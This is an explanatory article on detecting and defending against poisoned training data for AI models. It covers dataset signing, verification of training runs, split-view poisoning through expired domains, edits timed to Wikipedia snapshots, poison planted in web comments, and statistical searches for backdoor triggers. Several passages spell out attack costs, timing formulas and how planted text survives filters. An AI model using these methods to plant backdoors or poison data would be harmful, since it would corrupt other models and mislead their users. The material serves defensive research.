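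OpenSSF described dataset signatures as a later step. Speakers at an OpenSSF conference in June 2025 showed how one manifest could cover models, datasets and related files, so that a company could look up every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif would also cover training data, but Internet-Drafts are proposals that anyone can submit. A company can start without a standard, since a list of paths and hashes works equally well for a folder of data. It has to agree with its suppliers on how to sign each version and how to handle the processing steps in between.

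### Showing that a run used the approved data and nothing else

If the company has approved a Merkle root for its 100,000 messages, the training program can check each message against the root as it reads the data. It can then log the root, the hash of its own code, the random seed and the hash of the finished model. This protects well against an intruder in the storage system, but poorly against an engineer who controls the training program and can add a second source of data without logging it.

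An auditor could repeat the training and compare the models, but this takes as much compute as the original run. The models also wouldn't match exactly, because small numerical differences between runs add up, even on the same hardware. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method meant to use less compute. The trainer gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor then tests whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

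The trainer is not free to choose the random seed. It comes from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the records, and r is a short number that lets the trainer run more than one experiment. The seed s determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the records. Changing one bit of one record gives a completely different order, so a trainer can't easily invent another dataset afterwards and claim that it produced the same model.

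The auditor next measures the model's memorisation of individual records. Choi and colleagues define this as the average loss on records held out of training minus the loss on the record in question, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a record. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record, then fade. If many records in a segment show no jump, the trainer probably skipped them. Finally, the auditor can repeat the training for a few suspicious segments and check whether the resulting parameters are close to the reported ones.

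The main experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. With a 1% sample of the data, the auditor could distinguish segments trained on all the records from segments in which the trainer had left out as little as 5% of them. The new tests used about 1.3% of the computing needed for the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

The proposal was much weaker against added data, which a poisoner is most likely to use. An auditor can't test whether a model has memorized a record that the trainer never disclosed. Adding 5% of program code to one segment caused an unusually large change in the parameters, and repeating the segment confirmed it. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not yet detect backdoors.

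### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposes recording every training step and replaying a random few. Before each step, the software fingerprints the model's parameters, the optimiser's state (the running figures that the training algorithm keeps between steps) and the declared batch of data. After the step, it fingerprints the new parameters and state. It signs these fingerprints, links them to the previous entry by a hash, and discards the signing key.

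The software then uses a hash of the new entry to decide whether to replay the step, with a 1% chance in the experiments. The trainer has to commit to the result before finding out which steps will be replayed. To replay a step, the software restores the earlier state, runs the declared training code on the declared batch, and compares the outcome with the recorded one. If the real step used anything other than the declared batch, the replay produces different parameters, so the comparison detects added, removed and substituted data.

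Hashing all the parameters at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies them by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result, called a sketch. A change that leaves the sketch unchanged has to alter many parameters. During a replay, the software also compares one randomly chosen parameter directly, which gives it some chance of catching such a change. It also stores a hash of every passage of a set length in the training text, so someone with a suspicious passage can later check whether it was in the training data, even if the trainer keeps the rest private.

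If replaying a false step always exposes it, replaying a share p of the steps misses all k false ones with probability (1 − p)^k.

| False steps | Chance that all escape, 1% replayed | Chance that all escape, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 8% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | practically 0 |

Detection rates closely matched the theory in tests with sequences inserted, removed or substituted evenly throughout a run. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of poison that earlier research found effective. Choi and colleagues' method did poorly on insertions in the same comparison. Recording and replaying multiplied training time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11 for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors.

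Replaying a random sample of training steps is more likely to catch poisoned documents if they are spread evenly across the run than if they are concentrated in a few steps. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents totalling about 420,000 tokens were enough for a backdoor. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on batches of 491,520 tokens, so all 250 would fit into one step of that size, and replaying 1% of steps would miss that step 99% of the time. A model might not learn the backdoor reliably from a single step, but an attacker could use a handful of steps. A developer can replay more steps to reduce this risk, which is practical in a short fine-tuning run but takes a lot of compute in a long pretraining run.

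The proven guarantee is also weaker than the table suggests. An attacker who knows the sketch can search for changes it doesn't register, which only the comparison of single parameters could then detect. Liu and Sharma tried such a search on a model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch still detected the altered models, though a more skilled attacker might evade it.

A more serious weakness is that the signing software runs on the trainer's own computer. The practical version relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the program to make it hard to understand or alter. If the trainer extracts the keys anyway, the record is worthless. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to forge a valid record in eight hours, but they did not commission a full security audit. A stricter version would replace the obfuscated program with cryptographic proofs, which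 are still too slow for training large models. The auditor also has to inspect the model's starting parameters, because a backdoor already present there would not show up as a false step.

### Poison added before the first hash

All these methods compare data with an earlier version of itself, so they miss the attacker at supplier C, who relabelled the 200 messages before C computed its first hash. Even a perfect record of the training run would only confirm that the filter was trained on exactly the messages C delivered.

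Hashing data earlier shortens the period in which someone can change it undetected. If C's labelling tool had logged each label as soon as a labeller entered it, nobody could have hidden the 260 changes that labeller 3's account made later. But a labeller who enters the wrong label the first time makes no later change, so the log would contain nothing unusual.

A thief with C's private key can sign a poisoned version, and the company will accept it. VAMP does not address this, because Stokes and colleagues assume that the keys' certificates, the signing tools and the computers they run on are secure. C may notice this if its staff watch a public log for entries they did not make. C can then revoke the key, and if anyone can work out when the theft happened, the company can keep using the versions logged before it.

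An insider with permission to sign can sign poisoned data without stealing a key. The company can require a second person to sign each version, but this only helps if that person reviews what changed, because the hash alone doesn't show whether, say, 200 labels are wrong.

For data from the public web, the first hash usually comes from whoever downloaded the page or compiled the list of addresses. By then, anyone able to edit the page could already have poisoned it.

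## Checking data collected from the open web

Some web datasets are lists of addresses whose content each user has to download. Others are periodic copies of a single site, such as Wikipedia, or raw crawls of billions of pages. Developers can check some of these much better than others, because only some come with an earlier version they have reason to trust.

### Lists of web addresses

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a list of five billion web addresses with captions. It leaves out the images themselves because they would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing them could raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who trains on it downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the curators saw them, and by then a site may be serving something else. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues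 (2023) called attacks that exploit this delay split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address.

An attacker can replace images without breaking into anything, because a domain name lapses when its owner stops paying for it, and anyone can then buy it and serve new images from the old addresses. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and worked out which of those for sale carried the most images per dollar. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost about $60. The last column of the table below gives the minimum share of each dataset that $1,000 would have bought.

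| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | For sale at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older lists tend to be easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

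The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the list, so an attacker has to choose addresses whose captions already suit the purpose. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they found 1,000 entries on purchasable domains whose captions mentioned an unrelated object, such as an apple, and replaced their images with the target (0.00025% of the dataset). A model trained on the altered data gave the attacker's label to 60% of the targets. In a second test, the same number of replacements made the explicit-content filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject about 90% of the harmless images chosen as targets.

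The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. Among the CC-3M domains that hosted more than ten images, only one had changed hands and now served different pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements.

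### Hashes and harmless changes

Curators can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each picture next to its address. The download program then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. LAION-5B at first came with hashes of only the addresses and captions, which wouldn't have revealed an attack because they stay the same when a picture is replaced.

A hash check can reject harmless pictures, because websites resize, crop and recompress their pictures all the time. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, 62% of what was available, and left a third of the original dataset.

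Suppose an attacker had spent $1,000 on CC-3M and replaced 0.08% of it, about 2,640 pictures. The hash check would reject all of these and the 1.8 million pictures that had changed for other reasons, so only about one rejected picture in 680 would be poisoned. This low precision doesn't matter to developers who can do without the rejected data, but many can't. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

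A perceptual hash changes little or not at all when a picture is resized or recompressed, so it raises fewer false alarms. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, which is impractical with SHA-256. Comparing embeddings has the same weakness, and a strict threshold also causes false alarms. About five months after LAION-400M's release, Carlini and colleagues found 175 million pictures whose embeddings had changed even slightly (a cosine similarity below 0.99). They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and none looked malicious.

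Domain registration records narrow the search much better. In CC-3M, only three domains had both changed their pictures and apparently changed owner, even with exact hashes. The original owners of two of them had let their registrations lapse and then renewed them. A curator could check three domains in an afternoon, but the combined test would miss an attacker who hacks a site or who owned it from the start.

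The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends hashes for every listed item. It also recommends that curators periodically download their own lists again and remove or review whatever has changed. For CC-3M, reviewing the 1.8 million changed pictures at five seconds each would take 2,500 hours. Curators of larger lists would have to rely on automatic removal or on something like the ownership check.

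After Carlini and colleagues warned dataset maintainers, some of them published image hashes, covering six datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three more datasets came out after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

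That was the situation in 2024, when the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It is unclear whether all six sets of hashes are still available or how many users turn the check on. Two older datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes long before, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Because the live site forbids crawlers, developers train on snapshots, the complete copies that Wikipedia publishes. If a bad edit is on a page when the snapshot program reads it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call it frontrunning when an attacker times an edit to be captured in a snapshot.

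The timing was predictable. The program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in order of their identification numbers at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t₀′ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is the time at which the program reached the article during the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after the previous start, it would probably reach it about as long after the current start. Wikipedia published the start times, and the researchers estimated t′ by using the public edit history to see which edits were in the previous snapshot. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' later estimate of the true time.

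An attacker has to edit an article before it is copied into the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo the edit. Carlini and colleagues used the prediction errors and 18 months of reversion times to find the best time to edit. They estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 were more exposed than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes their schedules more predictable.

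The researchers made no edits, so these figures are calculations, not results of an attack. Wikipedia would probably block an account or address that made thousands of bad edits in a day, so an attacker would be unlikely to reach 6.5% in practice. For a small set of chosen articles, however, the estimate may be too low because it assumes one attempt per article and takes its reversion times only from edits that somebody noticed.

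One defence is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker then has to keep a bad edit in place for much of the snapshot period. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, a bad edit has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being present when its article is copied. Carlini and colleagues describe this as protecting 89.5% of articles.

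That 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimated without any defence because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberately cautious estimate for an attacker with imperfect timing, while the 10% assumes every edit lasts the average time, although volunteers undo half of them within five minutes. Randomising clearly helps against an attacker who can predict the time to the minute, but its benefit over the existing system is uncertain. Spreading the copying over a week would reduce the 10% to 1.5%, while five separate edits during a 24-hour snapshot would raise it to about 50%.

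The other defence is to hold the copy back for a while and apply any corrections volunteers make before releasing it. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would increase the share of vandalism that volunteers undo from 50% to 90%. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text from the copy.

Delay is the better defence because it works even if the attacker can predict the schedule, but it still depends on somebody noticing the edit. It gives less protection to articles that few people watch and to languages with few moderators, and a subtle change that looks reasonable to readers may survive any waiting period.

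Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In guidance from May 2025, NSA and its partners still described snapshots as happening at known times and urged Wikipedia to randomise or delay them. This suggests that Wikimedia had adopted neither defence, but the guidance takes its figures from the earlier research, and NSA and its partners may not have checked again. It is unclear whether Wikimedia has changed its procedure since then.

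### Pages with no original version

Most pretraining text comes from general crawls rather than curated lists or Wikipedia, especially the crawls of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of billions of web pages. Common Crawl could publish a hash of each page, but it could only hash its crawler's own copy, which is the first version available and has not been examined by anyone.

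Comparing a downloaded page with an older crawl of the same address doesn't reliably show whether the page has been poisoned. A news site replaces its front page several times a day, and a shop may rewrite every product description. Carlini and colleagues observe that there is no realistic limit on how much a legitimate page may change between two visits. The comparison is also impossible for new pages, which have no earlier copy.

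One proposed defense is to check whether different websites agree, for instance by trusting a caption only if it accompanies the same picture on many of them. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. NSA's guidance recommends this to anyone who uses crawled data, but neither the guidance nor the proposal reports a test of it.

Accepting data only when several domains agree would probably not work well on its own. If a developer requires five domains to agree, an attacker can register five new ones for perhaps $50. The developer therefore also has to establish that the sites are independent by checking who owns them, when they first appeared and whether they copy from one another. Fifty newspapers that print the same agency report, for example, amount to one source. The rule would also discard a lot of honest material, because something like a photograph of a village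 hall may appear on only one site.

Checking whether several sites carry the same content works better for captions and simple factual claims than for ordinary prose, because most paragraphs on the web appear only once. A backdoor document makes no claim that other sites could confirm. Curation pipelines usually delete repeated text, so a developer would have to count copies before deduplication.

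The NSA's guidance goes further and advises organisations that cannot examine crawled data properly not to use it until some infrastructure for trust exists. A company that needs a spam filter may be able to follow this advice, but a developer of large language models would have to give up most of its training text.

### Text inserted through public comments

Owning a website is not the only way to put text on it. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections in July 2026 with a method they call HALFLIFE, which estimates the probability that inserted text reaches a training set. It multiplies the probabilities of three steps:

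P(included) = P(page can take the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Researchers took pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, that favoured one brand over another. They posted nothing on live websites. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse, a program that extracts the main text from a page, and through the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

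For a million crawled pages, the chain works out as follows.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain comes to about 0.13% of the crawl. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which means 68 million comments in a crawl of two billion pages.

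They also calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set, the number that sufficed for a backdoor in the 2025 experiments, would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But each document in those experiments contained hundreds of random tokens, whereas a comment is a few dozen words at the foot of someone else's page, so the number of comments needed for a backdoor is unknown.

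Some of the assumptions behind the 0.13% estimate probably make it too high. A page that displays comments may no longer accept them, may require an account, or may have protection against automated posting that isn't visible in the stored copy. Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments had forms that people could use without an account. If attackers could post only on those pages, and those pages passed the later steps as often as other pages with comments, the estimate would fall to 0.03%. The estimate also comes from one crawl and one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

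The same method can also rule out a route of attack. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks insert ads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. Even when the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, no advertiser's wording appeared in the extracted text.

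### What the inserted text did to trained models

Graf and colleagues trained their models on controlled amounts of the same kind of text, measured as a share of tokens. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so if the average page has 1,000 tokens, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.007% of all tokens. Of the three poisoning rates they tested, 0.01% is the closest to this estimate of the most an attacker could add through comments. The figures below show how often models preferred the attacker's choice at that rate.

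| Parameters | Clean | Poisoned | Clean, after instruction tuning | Poisoned, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 68.4% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.2% | 51.3% | 54.6% |

The larger models were more susceptible to poisoning before instruction tuning but kept less of the effect afterwards. The largest ended up only 3.3 percentage points above the clean model, and this gap was slightly smaller with ten times as much poison.

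Text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant is easy to search for, so the researchers also tried poison written as plain questions and answers with no labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the unlabelled version moved the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning, nearly as much as the labelled one, but its effect disappeared after tuning. An attacker who hides the poison better may therefore lose some of its lasting influence, at least in small models.

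### Why quality filters are not poison detectors

The filters in this chain removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their ordinary comments. As a poison detector, they would have a false-positive rate almost as high as their detection rate. They removed most of the poisoned pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

The first group of filters applies rules about blocked addresses, document length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. The language filter keeps a page if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality classifier scores the text and compares the score with a threshold for the page's topic. Developers typically train such classifiers to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or looks educational.

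These checks all judge the document as a whole. In an 800-word article, a 37-word comment is less than 5% of the text and can hardly change the score. They also don't test whether statements are true, and a fluent false sentence looks much like a fluent true one. Deduplicating whole documents had no effect on survival either, because two different articles with the same comment are still different documents.

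Filters may still remove crude poison, such as a page that consists mainly of random characters. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text in a cleaner style before training on it, which removes more of this poison. Graf and colleagues tested rephrasing on four kinds of poison. After GPT-4o-mini rephrased the pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of them and instructions to repeat a passage in 1.0%. A trigger attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%, but the harmful content itself survived in 70.0%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

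Rewriting thus helps against backdoors that depend on an odd string but does little against planted beliefs. An attacker who expects rewriting could choose a trigger made of ordinary words, which a paraphrase might keep.

### Checks designed for comments

Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs should separate comments from the main text, so that developers can delete them or filter them more strictly. This looks the most promising of their suggestions, since deleting all comments removes that route for poisoning without the need to recognise each bad comment. It should also be practical. WordPress, a common program for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so rules for one system would cover most cases. The drawback is that deleting comments also removes useful discussion, and would leave nothing on forum pages, which consist of users' posts.

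A pipeline could also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. By the figures above, these pages make up about 0.8% of the crawl, so even excluding them would remove little text. Because this filter uses only the source, most of the pages it discarded would be clean. It would also miss comments from attackers who create accounts.

The third proposal is to compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. This would raise many false alarms, because active discussions constantly get new comments, and it would miss any comment already present at the first crawl. The check would probably work better if the developer also looked for similar comments on unrelated sites. A claim that appears under 300 articles between one crawl and the next deserves attention, even if each page looks normal.

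Someone can defeat the agreement rule described earlier by planting the same claim in comments on 300 sites with different owners and long histories. The rule would treat that agreement as reassuring. A developer who uses agreement as evidence should therefore count only the main text and leave comments out.

All of these checks need information that pipelines often throw away. Once a page has been converted to plain text, nobody can tell which sentences came from the article and which from its readers. The pipeline has to record the address, the crawl date and the part of the page before extracting the text. Graf and colleagues didn't test any of the three proposals, so the proposals' false-positive rates are unknown.

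### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose stated aim was to sabotage AI models by feeding poisoned training data to AI companies' crawlers. The project's members remained anonymous. Futurism relied on earlier coverage by The Register, whose source claimed that members worked for major American AI companies.

The project is evidence that people want to poison web data and are willing to organise to do it, which was less clear when Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks and found none. But no public measurement shows that the project has changed a trained model, and Futurism left open how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could filter the material out.

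People can easily mistake other problems for poisoned training data, as a later case shows. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributed the error partly to a Reddit group that invents stories to mislead AI systems and partly to the software mixing up its sources. The search tool writes its answers from pages it finds when a user asks a question, so it can repeat an invented story that the underlying model never saw in training. Checks on training data would not have prevented the error.

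## Exploring a dataset for signs of tampering

When a batch of data has no trusted earlier version, the developer can't use hashes to check whether somebody altered it and has to examine the content. One way to do this is exploratory data analysis, which means summarising and plotting a dataset before settling on a hypothesis. The statistician John Tukey promoted it from the 1970s because he thought statisticians put too much effort into testing hypotheses and too little into finding them.

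Exploring the data is a good way to look for poisoning because the defender rarely knows what the attacker did. Tukey called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated" in a 1980 passage reproduced in Healthy Algorithms' *Tukey quote I half-remembered*.

### Exploration and confirmation

Exploratory and classical analysis differ in the order of their steps, according to NIST's *How Does Exploratory Data Analysis differ from Classical Data Analysis?* In classical analysis, the analyst collects the data, chooses a model and then analyses the data under that model. In exploratory analysis, the analyst examines the data straight after collecting it, and the results suggest a model. NIST adds that analysts freely mix the two in practice.

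In the spam example, a confirmatory test starts with a fixed question, such as whether C's share of spam differs from the other suppliers'. Its false-positive rate is known in advance, but it covers only that question. Exploration may turn up a phrase that nobody would have thought to test, but with an unknown false-positive rate, because the rate depends on how many charts the analyst looked at and what would have seemed odd in each.

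The 2025 blog post *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* argues that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model. This is fair, because a chart looks strange only compared with what someone expected. An analyst who writes down each supplier's expected spam share before opening the chart will therefore find it harder to explain away an odd result. But the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis still matters for false alarms, which are much easier to count when the analyst chose the test beforehand.

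### A working order

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The early steps also catch problems that could affect later results. For instance, an undetected block of blank labels would distort every label share calculated afterward.

| Step | Tampering it can expose | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and missing values | Deleted or added records | A failed transfer |
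| Ranges and impossible values | Carelessly invented records | A change of units |
| Label shares | Relabelling in bulk | Different customers |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | Repeated poison, copies with conflicting labels | Templates and mailing lists |
| Timestamps | A burst of new records or edits | A bulk import |
| Relations between fields | Edits to one field but not the others | Typing errors |
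| Breakdowns by source | Tampering confined to one supplier, website or account | Honest differences between sources |

In the spam example, every supplier delivered 20,000 messages, so the counts show no sign of tampering. The label shares give a faint hint, because 19% of C's messages are labelled spam, compared with 20% elsewhere. The hint gets stronger if the analyst repeats this step for each labeller. Labeller 3 handled 5,000 messages, of which about 1,000 should be labelled spam, but only 800 (16%) are. C's other labellers are still at 20%. Breakdowns by source come last in the table, but they mostly repeat the earlier steps on smaller groups.

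Timestamps help if C kept a label history. Suppose labeller 3 normally sets about 500 labels a day and one evening changes 200 old ones within an hour. A chart of label changes per hour would have an obvious spike. The same spike would appear if a manager had asked labeller 3 to correct a misunderstanding, so the analyst has to ask why the labels changed.

To find exact copies, the analyst hashes the text of each record and looks for repeated hashes. Near-copies require a measure of similarity. A common one breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

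J = (runs in both A and B) / (runs in A or B or both)

A 38-word comment has 34 such runs. If an attacker changes one word in the middle, five of the runs change and 29 remain, so J = 29/39, or 0.74, and the two comments are clearly related. But if the same comment appears unchanged under two different 800-word articles, each page has 834 runs and only 34 are shared, so J is about 0.02. To find comments like those Graf and colleagues inserted, the analyst has to search for repeated passages as well as similar documents.

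Near-copies with conflicting labels are especially worth checking. Spammers send the same text to thousands of people, so some of the 200 relabelled messages probably have near-copies labelled spam in the other suppliers' data. This check has to come before deduplication, which might keep the relabelled copy and remove the correctly labelled one.

### Tables

Tables of numbers and categories are the easiest data to explore because most fields have known limits. Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, list several simple measures of data quality, including the share of fields that are filled in, the number of records delivered divided by the number expected, and the share of records that break no rule. A typical rule might be that a reply cannot predate the message it answers.

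Invented data is often too evenly distributed. In real tables, ages bunch together and many prices end in 99, whereas a simple random number generator makes every value about equally common. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tampered with open research datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, then had AI agents audit them. The best predictors of an agent rating a poisoned dataset as high-risk were conflicts with related datasets and simple anomalies such as uniform distributions or impossible values.

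Researchers did this tampering deliberately, and it targeted agents that analyse data, not models that train on it. They also chose methods that took little effort. The attacker at C kept real messages and changed only their labels, so no values in the table are impossible or too evenly spread.

### Images

An analyst can start by comparing the files' dimensions, formats, compression settings and dates. Someone who pastes a small trigger into a photograph has to save the file again, which may give it different compression settings from the supplier's other photographs. Different settings are weak evidence of tampering in images from the web, because websites routinely recompress them.

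The next step is to look at the pictures in sheets of thumbnails, sorted by label and source. At 100 thumbnails a sheet, 5,000 pictures take 50 sheets, which one person can look through in about an hour. A picture of a dog labelled as a cat is easy to spot this way, and so is a large sticker that appears on many pictures. The reviewer would miss the tiny pixel changes in Zahálka's attack.

Cutting out the same corner of every picture and counting identical pieces works better than averaging all the pictures with one label, at least for a trigger that is always in the same place and looks exactly the same. Averaging rarely helps because a few altered pictures barely change the result. If 50 of 5,000 pictures have a white square (brightness 255) in a corner whose average brightness is otherwise 120, the average there rises by only 1.35. A search for exact or perceptual duplicates can also turn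 up the same picture under two labels.

### Text

Text has few fixed limits, so the analyst mostly counts its features and looks for irregularities. Document lengths should form a fairly smooth curve, and a spike at one length suggests a template or a program that cut the text off. The shares of each language and web domain should be close to those of earlier crawls. A list of the most common ten-word phrases shows repeated text.

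Rare strings are harder to use as signs of tampering. A trigger made of random characters might appear in only 250 documents, but so might a product code, a username or a spelling mistake. In a corpus of 155 million documents, that is 1.6 documents per million, and many harmless strings are about as rare.

Embeddings help the analyst find messages that have similar meanings but different wording. The analyst groups the embeddings into clusters, or plots them as a map in which each message is a point, and colours the points by label. Most clusters are topics, such as football or invoices. In the spam example, the text of the 200 poisoned messages is genuine spam, so they would probably appear as points labelled "legitimate" in the middle of a spam cluster. The analyst would also find borderline messages and messages mislabelled by accident there.

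### Finding the trigger in a table of phrases and labels

A phrase-label table lists the phrases in a labelled dataset, how many records contain each one, and how often those records have a given label. Suppose the attacker's trigger is "parking rebate", which occurs in the 200 relabelled messages from C and in 60 messages from the other suppliers, 57 of them labelled spam.

| Phrase | Messages from C | Of these, spam | Messages from A, B, D and E | Of these, spam | Spam share, all five |
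|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free delivery" | 300 | 47% | 1,200 | 48% | 48% |
| "see you on Monday" | 250 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| "parking rebate" | 200 | 0% | 60 | 95% | 22% |

The trigger looks ordinary in the last column because 19.8% of the whole purchase is labelled spam. Splitting the table by supplier exposes it, because messages with this phrase are nearly always labelled spam at four suppliers and never at supplier C.

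Anyone who already suspected "parking rebate" could check it in seconds, but without that clue the analyst has to go through all the phrases. At 100 words each, the messages contain about 10 million two-word phrases, counting repeats. If 50,000 distinct phrases are common enough to analyse, comparing each supplier with the rest for each phrase takes 250,000 comparisons. The trigger might also be a single word, a whole sentence, or two words that are far apart, and each possibility adds another long list to check.

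A program can rank the candidates by a score:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of records that contain the phrase, p̂ is the share of those records with a given label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. The score measures how far p̂ is from p₀, in units of the variation expected by chance.

If "parking rebate" had occurred only in C's 200 messages, every message containing it would be labelled legitimate, compared with 80.2% of the whole purchase, which gives z ≈ 7. The innocent phrase "See you on Monday" scores nearly 17 because it occurs in more messages. If the attacker had instead relabelled 200 legitimate messages as spam, the score would be about 28. Poison is therefore much harder to see in such a ranking when it has the more common label.

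Pretraining text has no labels, but the analyst can count other attributes instead, such as the language of the next sentence or the month of the crawl. For example, a phrase in English documents that is nearly always followed by German would stand out. Souly and colleagues tested a language-switching backdoor that worked this way.

### How well the phrase-label score works

He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the score as a filter in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They planted backdoors in four English datasets and calculated the score of every word with every label. They flagged words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations or more from the average, and deleted the records that combined such a word with the suspicious label. The method needs neither trusted reference data nor a trained model. The results below are for datasets in which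 20% of the records were poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoned records missed | Clean records wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 0% | 0.3% to 24.6% |
| A certain sentence structure | 0.5% to 25.9% | 1.1% to 26.5% |

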